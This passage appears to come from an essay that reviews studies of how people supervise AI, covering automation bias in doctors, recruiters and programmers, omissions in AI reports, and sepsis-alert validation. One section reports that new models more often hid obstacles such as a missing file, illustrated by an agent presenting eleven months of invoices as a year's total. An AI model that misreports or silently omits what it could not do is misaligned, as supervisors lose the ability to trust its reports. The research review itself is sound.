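An experiment with only 36 participants can't show much about what makes people better or worse at checking. For *Bias in the Loop*, which the *International AI Safety Report* cites, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online for a simpler task. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure attributed to an AI, such as the company's emissions for 2020, appeared above each table, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves, modelling the errors on ones that language models had made with the same material.

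They varied three things at random:

- whether a participant who rejected a figure had to type in the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95

They scored only the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong and three were right.

People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct figure. They let more wrong figures through, as one would expect when corrections take more work, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who did not have to type anything, and there was no difference once the researchers controlled for differences between participants. Tracking accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed that supervisors were accepting more of the AI's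 errors.

These accuracy figures are not impressive. Someone who rejected all seven suggestions without reading them would have scored 57%.

The bonus made no meaningful difference. This may not contradict the incentive models in the previous section, in which workers check as much as it pays them to. The bonus was only £0.75, nine out of ten participants would not get it, and most people could not have caught some of the errors however much they were paid. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be recognised only by applying the definitions in the instructions. In one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% judged it correctly. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may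 already have been doing their best. If so, better pay would not have helped, though better training might have.

Three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make participants more careful later. The design didn't include telling them that those suggestions were wrong, so only people who noticed the errors could have learned from them. The programmers had much more feedback to learn from, because they saw failed checks and later their own results.

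Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. Of the final sample, 1,230 people had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. The more sceptical respondents accepted fewer wrong suggestions and rejected more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. The AI in this experiment was wrong more often than it was right, which favoured sceptics, so the result doesn't show that employers should hire them as supervisors. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same sceptics might still catch more errors, but most of their objections could well be mistaken.

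### Do people and AI do better together?

Both experiments measured how people handle the AI's errors, but not whether the pair did better than the AI or the person would have done alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that allowed this comparison. On average, people with AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

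When people were better at a task than the AI, adding the AI tended to help, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse. In one experiment, people distinguished real hotel reviews from fake ones with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. The bird-watchers presumably had some idea of when to overrule the AI, whereas people who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for doing so. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text, looked more promising, but there were far fewer experiments on them.

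As AI improves, more supervised systems will resemble the hotel review case. Double counting shared evidence, as in Amin and colleagues' model, may be one reason for the losses.

However, the average is not enough to decide whether to keep a supervisor. These experiments mostly score each case equally, so stopping a rare disaster counts no more than getting any other case right.

### When the AI leaves something out

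In the experiments on programmers and emissions tables, the errors appeared on the screen. Supervisors have more trouble catching omissions, because a report that leaves something out can look complete.

Shin's study, in which models asked about a lung nodule often left out a second, dangerous finding, also included an image test. It was based on an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had inserted. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images and asked four models to count the pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and its smaller version never mentioned the star, and two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything they saw, the same four models mentioned the star in 79% to 96% of cases.

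To separate omission from inability, Shin counts a case only if the model reported the object when asked the open question. The gap is the share of those cases in which the model does not mention the object under the narrow instruction. This is a sensible control, although in the image study Shin worded the open question as a request for "anything unexpected or artificial", which comes close to asking for the star. Two of the twelve images were not X-rays and two scenes were accidental duplicates, but excluding them did not change the direction of the results.

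One objection is that the models were just following instructions. This is true of the strictest version of the nodule test, in which Shin told the models to report only the nodule, and none mentioned the dangerous finding. Shin replies that the people in the gorilla experiments were also following instructions, and that a narrow task produces the omission in both cases. The distinction matters little to the supervisor. If a hospital asks for a nodule work-up and assumes that the AI would mention a collapsed lung, but the AI's instructions cover only the nodule, no one is responsible for reporting the collapsed lung unless a doctor also reads the whole scan.

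The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious, so designers can't assume that a result from one field holds in another. As a remedy, Shin tested a second AI process with an open-ended brief to look for anything important the first had left out. It restored every missing finding in 24 scenarios. That is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a second model that shares the first one's weaknesses would miss the same things. The second process also costs money on every case, and Shin notes that designers narrow an AI's task partly to keep it affordable.

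AI agents can also fail to report problems in their own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in its section "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

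Suppose a company asks an agent to total a year's invoices, and the file for March is missing. If the agent mentions the missing file, the accountant will look for it. If it instead adds up the other eleven months and presents the result as the year's total, the failure is silent, because the accountant sees a tidy table with a plausible number. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the silent defects, which suggests that the accountant may well approve the total.

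A buyer could easily overlook this change, because the new models behaved as well as or better than the old one in most other respects. But a supervisor who doesn't repeat the work depends heavily on the agent to report what it could not do. OpenAI's tests measured the models' behaviour. Measuring how many of the omissions a person would catch requires testing people and models together.

### How far laboratory catch rates carry over

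The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than most companies would accept. Half of the code that passed the checks had a defect, as did four of the seven scored suggestions in the emissions task. Researchers plant so many errors because they could not otherwise collect enough of them. If an agent makes one silent error in 1,000 tasks, observing 30 errors would take about 30,000 tasks, or 3,000 hours of participants' time at six minutes per task. The incentive models in the previous section predict that people check less when errors are rare, so catch rates in real use could be lower than these experiments suggest.

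Other differences could push the results either way. Participants know researchers are watching them, and some suspect a trick, which should make them more careful than they would be at work. But nothing bad happens if they miss something. One of the programmers said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the work had been important.

A catch rate also depends on which errors the researchers chose. The programmers caught 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another, so a different set of tasks could have produced an overall rate almost anywhere between those two figures, instead of 39%. A company that wants to know its catch rate has to test its supervisors on the kinds of errors its AI makes.

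Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to apply elsewhere than the rates themselves, though the size of the effect may differ. Parasuraman and colleagues changed only the pattern of reliability, and Beck and colleagues assigned the typing requirement at random, so it is reasonable to think that these changes caused the differences that followed. Short experiments can't show what happens to a supervisor who works with the same AI for a year, and Bainbridge expected the loss of skill to matter most over such long periods.

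Most of the participants were not experts. The emissions task deliberately required no specialist knowledge, and only seven of the programmers described themselves as advanced. Expertise seems to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and intermediate programmers 39%, but even advanced programmers fixed only 57%. People with more experience of using AI agents did no better than those with less.

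## Experiments with doctors who received wrong AI advice

Doctors know far more about the work they supervise than most participants in those experiments did. They also make mistakes without AI, so researchers can measure the harm from bad advice only if they know what the doctors would have decided on their own. Several of the best-known experiments with doctors lack that comparison.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

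Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI starts to fail. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. For each recording, they also saw an AI's classification, which the researchers had edited by hand to control its errors. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, based on published results for AI of this kind.

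The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also the catch rate for that block.

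Half of the doctors classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer, which provides a baseline. Their unassisted accuracy stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings were not getting harder. In the first block, when the AI was right 90% of the time, doctors using it did worse than the AI alone. From the second block on, when the AI no longer worked well, doctors using it did worse than the baseline group did unaided.

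Few participants realised that the AI had become less reliable, even though it had just been wrong ten times in a row. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that it had, and 18 (37.5%) said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. The other 30 did not report a decline.

The table shows how often a doctor and the AI would disagree, and who would be right when they did, if the doctor were right 80% of the time and the doctor's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's.

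| AI's true accuracy | Disagreements per ten recordings | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% (first block) | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% (second block) | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% (third block) | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% (fourth block) | 8.0 | 0% |

A doctor who believes the AI's advertised accuracy can reasonably defer to the AI in any single disagreement. The malfunction shows up only in the number of disagreements, so someone has to count them. The experiment left this separate function to doctors who were busy listening to heart sounds.

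Participants also rated their confidence in each classification and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the system. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own initial answers had fallen significantly by the third block, but trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. If this order is real, the disagreements led doctors to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI, even though their own accuracy had not changed. Doctors who doubt themselves in this way are less likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong.

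The evidence for the order is thin, though, and Schlicker and colleagues call their interpretation tentative. Over the whole experiment, confidence after seeing the advice fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell almost equally, from 3.40 to 3.03. Participants also rated their confidence ten times in each block but their trust only twice. This makes trust the noisier measure, so a fall in it could take longer to reach statistical significance even if both fell at the same speed.

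The design has other limits. Every participant went through the blocks in the same order and heard the same ten recordings in each block, so fatigue or the choice of recordings could have affected the results, though the steady unassisted accuracy makes this less of a concern. A bigger limit is that the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. Real malfunctions may well be subtler, such as an AI starting to miss one type of murmur, and I expect doctors would find those harder to notice. But doctors in a clinic would also have the patient and other test results to go on.

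### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing means making people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. This gives doctors something to compare the advice with, which should make automation bias less likely. Schlicker and colleagues expected cognitive forcing to help, but it didn't. In the last block, participants who committed to an answer first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

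This is weak evidence that forcing does harm. The two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but a simple comparison of the last block alone gives p ≈ 0.09. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The result does make a large benefit unlikely in this setting.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion, all of which the researchers counted as forcing. When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient at these rates:

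- 49% with no AI
- 27% with forcing
- 8% when the suggestion and explanation appeared at once

Forcing thus recovered a little under half of the performance lost to the AI's mistakes. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, it made no significant difference, and participants tended to like an interface less if they did better with it when the AI was wrong. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly from each other, so the benefit may have come as much from pausing to think as from committing to an answer. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions if they saw the AI's recommendation only after making their own decision.

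The results may have differed because the meal AI's mistakes were easy to see. It went wrong by failing to recognise an ingredient, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already picked the bread could see that bread was missing. The heart-sound AI gave only a verdict. A doctor who disagreed could replay the recording but couldn't check the AI's reasoning.

Explanations aren't a reliable fix either, as the 8% figure shows. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

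People can also abandon an answer they have already given. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

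Forcing may still be useful to the hospital because it records what doctors thought before they saw the AI's answer. Software could then count disagreements between the two. In the heart-sound experiment, such a count would probably have revealed the malfunction even though most doctors missed it. Schlicker and colleagues add that independent assessments may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though they take more time per case.

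### How much experience helps

More than a third of the heart-sound participants were students, but Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference to their results. Experiments in radiology suggest that it can.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

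| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. They resisted wrong advice better than the other groups but still got only 46% of those cases right, and that figure is rough because there were only five of them.

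When the AI's advice was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. If a hospital tested its radiologists with an AI that made no errors during the test, it would conclude that a novice could supervise the AI as well as a veteran. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on about 62% of the 40 mammograms, compared with 70% if they had accepted every suggestion.

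Nobody in this experiment read mammograms without advice, so the 60-point drop for inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If they would have scored 50% alone, for example, right advice raised their score by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 30.

Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues included the missing baseline, readings without AI, in a pilot study published in July 2026. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers assessed mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. Among cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at those images slightly less closely when using the AI, with 0.44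 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

False marks did not have the same effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% without AI. On one normal mammogram, the AI flagged three areas with low scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. These readers therefore handled the AI's false marks better than its missed cancers, as one would expect if they used the marks to decide where to look.

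False alarms may also mislead less experienced doctors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* compared how nine readers assessed brain scans with and without false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested only nine readers in three groups, too few to show how much experience usually helps, but its result is in the same direction as the mammogram experiment's.

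These experiments don't show that AI makes radiologists worse overall, because researchers chose cases in which the AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, notes that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomized studies, while randomized trials, including a large Swedish trial of breast screening, found that AI support improved detection.

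### Doctors trained to question AI

Training is a common response to automation bias. In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

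The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with conventional resources. The researchers left all six recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and inserted errors into three of them for the other half. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
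| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

People usually quote the adjusted differences, which are estimates from a statistical model. Adjustment moves the result by a few points, which isn't surprising with 22 doctors in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference in reasoning scores is 8.3 to 19.7 points, which includes the raw difference.

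Both figures probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If they average all six cases, and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the raw gap on those three was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors.

Twenty hours of training did not prevent the problem, but the trial cannot show whether the training helped. Every doctor had received it, so there was no untrained group for comparison, and untrained doctors might have done even worse.

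### Was it the AI or the wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A textbook misprint or a senior colleague's mistaken opinion might have misled the same doctors just as badly. If so, the trial measured how people respond to bad advice in general, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

The trial can't settle this objection, because all the advice came from ChatGPT. It also can't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because no group worked without advice. If doctors would have scored 73% on their own, the group that received errors did no worse than it would have without AI, but gained less than the others.

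A better trial would give one group of doctors no advice and two groups identical wrong advice, labelled as an AI's for one group and as a colleague's for the other. Suppose doctors without advice score 75%. If wrong advice lowers the score to 60% under either label, the objection is right. If the score is 70% with the colleague's label and 60% with the AI's, wrong information accounts for 5 points of the loss and the AI label for the other 10. Two more groups should receive correct advice, one under each label. If doctors simply give more weight to an AI's advice, those who see the AI label should score higher than those who see the colleague's when the advice is correct.

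The heart-sound experiment and Yan Chen's mammogram study did measure how doctors performed without assistance, so they show that wrong AI advice can make doctors perform worse than no advice. But neither compared AI advice with the same advice from a person, so the objection applies to them too.

If doctors defer to AI in particular, hospitals might help by telling them how often it fails. But if any plausible advice misleads them, doctors need a way to check the recommendation itself, such as a test whose result would differ if the recommendation were wrong.

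### Warning lights

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomized trial, which tried to make doctors more suspicious of incorrect AI recommendations. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors each assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. Unlike in the first trial, both groups received the errors. One group also saw two "nudges", cues meant to steer attention without restricting choice: ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation.

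According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's entry for the trial, the light's color depended on the average confidence that three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, gave the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Qazi and colleagues report that doctors who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). That is a useful gain if it holds up, but the interval includes very small gains. The registered plan was for 50 participants, so a repeat with a sample size fixed in advance would be reassuring.

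The traffic light is more than a nudge, because it is a second automated check that gave doctors information about each case that the other group did not have. It is unclear from the trial whether the accuracy figure had any effect, because the same doctors saw both cues. In the heart-sound experiment, Schlicker and colleagues suspected that a quoted accuracy of 96% had made doctors trust the AI too much.

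The errors in the experiment may also have been easier for the light to catch than those in a clinic, because the researchers had inserted them and ChatGPT had not made them itself. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 may well give the same wrong answer with high confidence, and the other two models behind the light may give it too. The light would then be green or orange on a wrong recommendation. Doctors who had learned to rely on it might check less than they would without it, as happened with the prescribing software that failed to flag errors. Someone therefore has to notice when the light fails, as with the alarm filter on the ward.

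### When doctors improve on bad advice

Poor advice does not always lead doctors into error. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose one of 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Five specialists had rated every option beforehand.

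The AI in this experiment made its own mistakes. When the researchers evaluated it on the records of 6,928 patients, it appeared to do better than the original doctors, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. In the experiment's cases, always following its single recommended treatment would have led to an optimal choice 31.8% of the time. Doctors who saw the recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for doctors without AI. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but there was no sign of the losses seen in the heart-sound experiment.

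The doctors still relied on the AI to some extent. They chose its exact plan in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% for unaided doctors, and this increase did not depend significantly on whether the advice was good. Many chose a treatment one step away from the recommendation, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the drugs, and this seems to have protected them from the bad advice. They tended to do this when the advice was poor, and those adjusted plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. One doctor spent longer on the patient because it "felt like someone else was watching over me".

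Doctors who saw two or three options to consider made optimal choices 47.9% of the time, about the same as without AI. Those who saw options to avoid made optimal choices 42.9% of the time. The researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to leave more room for independent thought, but some doctors found several conflicting suggestions confusing.

The sepsis doctors could correct part of a plan, which is impossible when the only answers are "normal" and "abnormal". The experiment is consistent with Woods's argument that users should be able to do more than accept or reject a machine's answer, but it did not test it directly. The participants were also fully qualified specialists, most of them at academic hospitals, and they took a median of 106 seconds per decision. Sivaraman and colleagues chose only complex cases, so their results don't show whether doctors would examine a recommendation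 as critically in a routine case where the AI is usually right.

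## Studies of supervised AI in real work

In an experiment, researchers choose which AI errors people see and how often, whereas at work the AI makes its own errors and its supervisors have deadlines and other duties. Studies of real work are therefore more relevant to buyers, but they are harder to interpret because researchers often can't establish the right answer or rule out other changes that happened at the same time.

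### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

In a field experiment reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates to screen 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, and told the recruiters to choose based on mathematical ability alone, so he could score every decision. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

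Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with one of three AIs or with none. Those with an AI were told, truthfully, that it was right in more than 99%, about 85% or about 75% of cases. They also practised on 12 applications with feedback, using the AI for the last eight, before assessing the 32 that counted. Few supervisors get such good information about the AI they work with.

| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
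| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Popular accounts overstate this study's results by presenting them as proof that better AI makes people perform worse. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", but recruiters with the 75% AI were only one percentage point more accurate than those with the 85% AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence on a ten-point scale, recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.06 depending on the adjustments.

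The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else, although they didn't open significantly more sections of it. Those with the 85% AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The difference therefore seems to come from the weaker AI slowing recruiters down, rather than the better AI making them less attentive.

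Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy difference would replicate. He points out that the instructions also included warmer praise for the better AI, so recruiters may have reacted to the wording rather than the percentage. His main objection is that the 85% AI would have scored 85% unsupervised, and the recruiters lowered that to 74%.

Much of this loss probably came from distrust. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost never wrong overruled it 15% of the time. If "following" the AI means giving the same yes-or-no answer, the figures for the 85% AI imply that, in every 100 applications, recruiters corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overturned about 18 of its 85 correct answers. This estimate is rough, because the same calculation implies that recruiters caught 95% of the weaker AI's errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72%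 of the time on their own.

Radiologists have underused AI too. Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, interviewed Alex Moehring about an experiment with more than 225 of them. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but seeing its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident and fell when it was uncertain.

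Overreliance also happens in professional work when the AI's mistakes are hard to spot. Mollick describes an experiment with management consultants that included a problem the designers chose so that the AI would get it wrong. Of the consultants working without AI, 84% solved it, compared with 60 to 70% of those using AI. Because the problem was chosen deliberately, the result doesn't measure how often consultants meet such problems in practice.

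### Developers who misjudged the benefit

Dell'Acqua told his recruiters how accurate their AI was, but most people have to judge this from experience. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a randomized trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes when AI was allowed, and the developer would believe it had taken about 80.

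Supervising the AI may account for some of the lost time. The developers accepted fewer than half of its code suggestions, so they spent time reading and testing code they then threw away. They overestimated the benefit of working with the AI, though they do not seem to have trusted its code too much. An employer who relied on their opinion would have made the same mistake.

The slowdown finding is out of date. In February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the original trial were now about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The finding about self-assessment is less dated, since faster tools don't by themselves make people better at estimating how much time they save.

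### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Hospital managers who buy an AI for their staff are less directly involved in the work than those developers were. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical records software covers about half of US patients, released a model that regularly scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction tool. They used a standard measure, the AUROC, which is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 50%. The tool scored 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

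The records covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a typical alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Staff would have needed to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case, and the other 1,709 cases (67%) would have raised no alert.

A hospital could easily overlook the model's missed cases, because doctors recognise most sepsis themselves. Of the 2,552 patients, the model flagged only 183 whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time. The model could miss two-thirds of cases while most of those patients still got treatment, so the hospital's results might look normal. The misses would become a gap in care if managers trusted the advertised accuracy and cut back the nurses' own screening.

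One of the researchers told Michigan Medicine that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient becomes ill. A buyer who saw only Epic's percentage would not have known to ask how Epic defined sepsis.

Timing was another problem. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model could not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones before treatment began. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. The doctor learns nothing new from a high score after that order, but an evaluation that ignores timing may count it as a success. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUROCs from 47%, slightly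 worse than chance, to 83%.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To compare the versions, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

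| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version of the sepsis model was better at every site, but a hospital would still have to test it locally. The threshold score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more patients than it expected. The model also can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, this limitation excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test. If the model catches 60% of the rest, it gives advance warning in about 42 of every 100 sepsis cases.

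Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduced their number but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Two details in this study show how hard such a gap can be to find. The researchers wanted to run both versions without showing anyone the alerts, but could not because the hospitals relied on the alerts for care. They also counted sepsis only in patients who had received antibiotics and had samples taken for culture. If the model and the doctors both missed a patient's sepsis and nobody treated it, the patient counted as not having sepsis. The test therefore did not count the missed cases that matter most for a functional gap.

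As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the first, even though the problem found in the Michigan test had been published four years earlier.

### Colonoscopy after doctors get used to AI

The sepsis model's failures did limited harm as long as doctors could recognise sepsis without it. If skills fade without use, as Bainbridge argued, this protection may weaken over time. The first direct evidence of such fading with medical AI comes from colonoscopy.

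During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. They compared those from the three months before the centres introduced AI with those from the three months after.

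The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex.

This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation, existing trends and changes in the mix of patients. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who urges caution about blaming AI alone. One reason for caution is that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed.

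In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted colonoscopies, which was also below their 28.4% rate before they began using AI. If the AI helps doctors find adenomas, the patients or working conditions had probably changed as well. Alternatively, the doctors' skill may have declined, with the AI making up for only half of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unassisted detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*.

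A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
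| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
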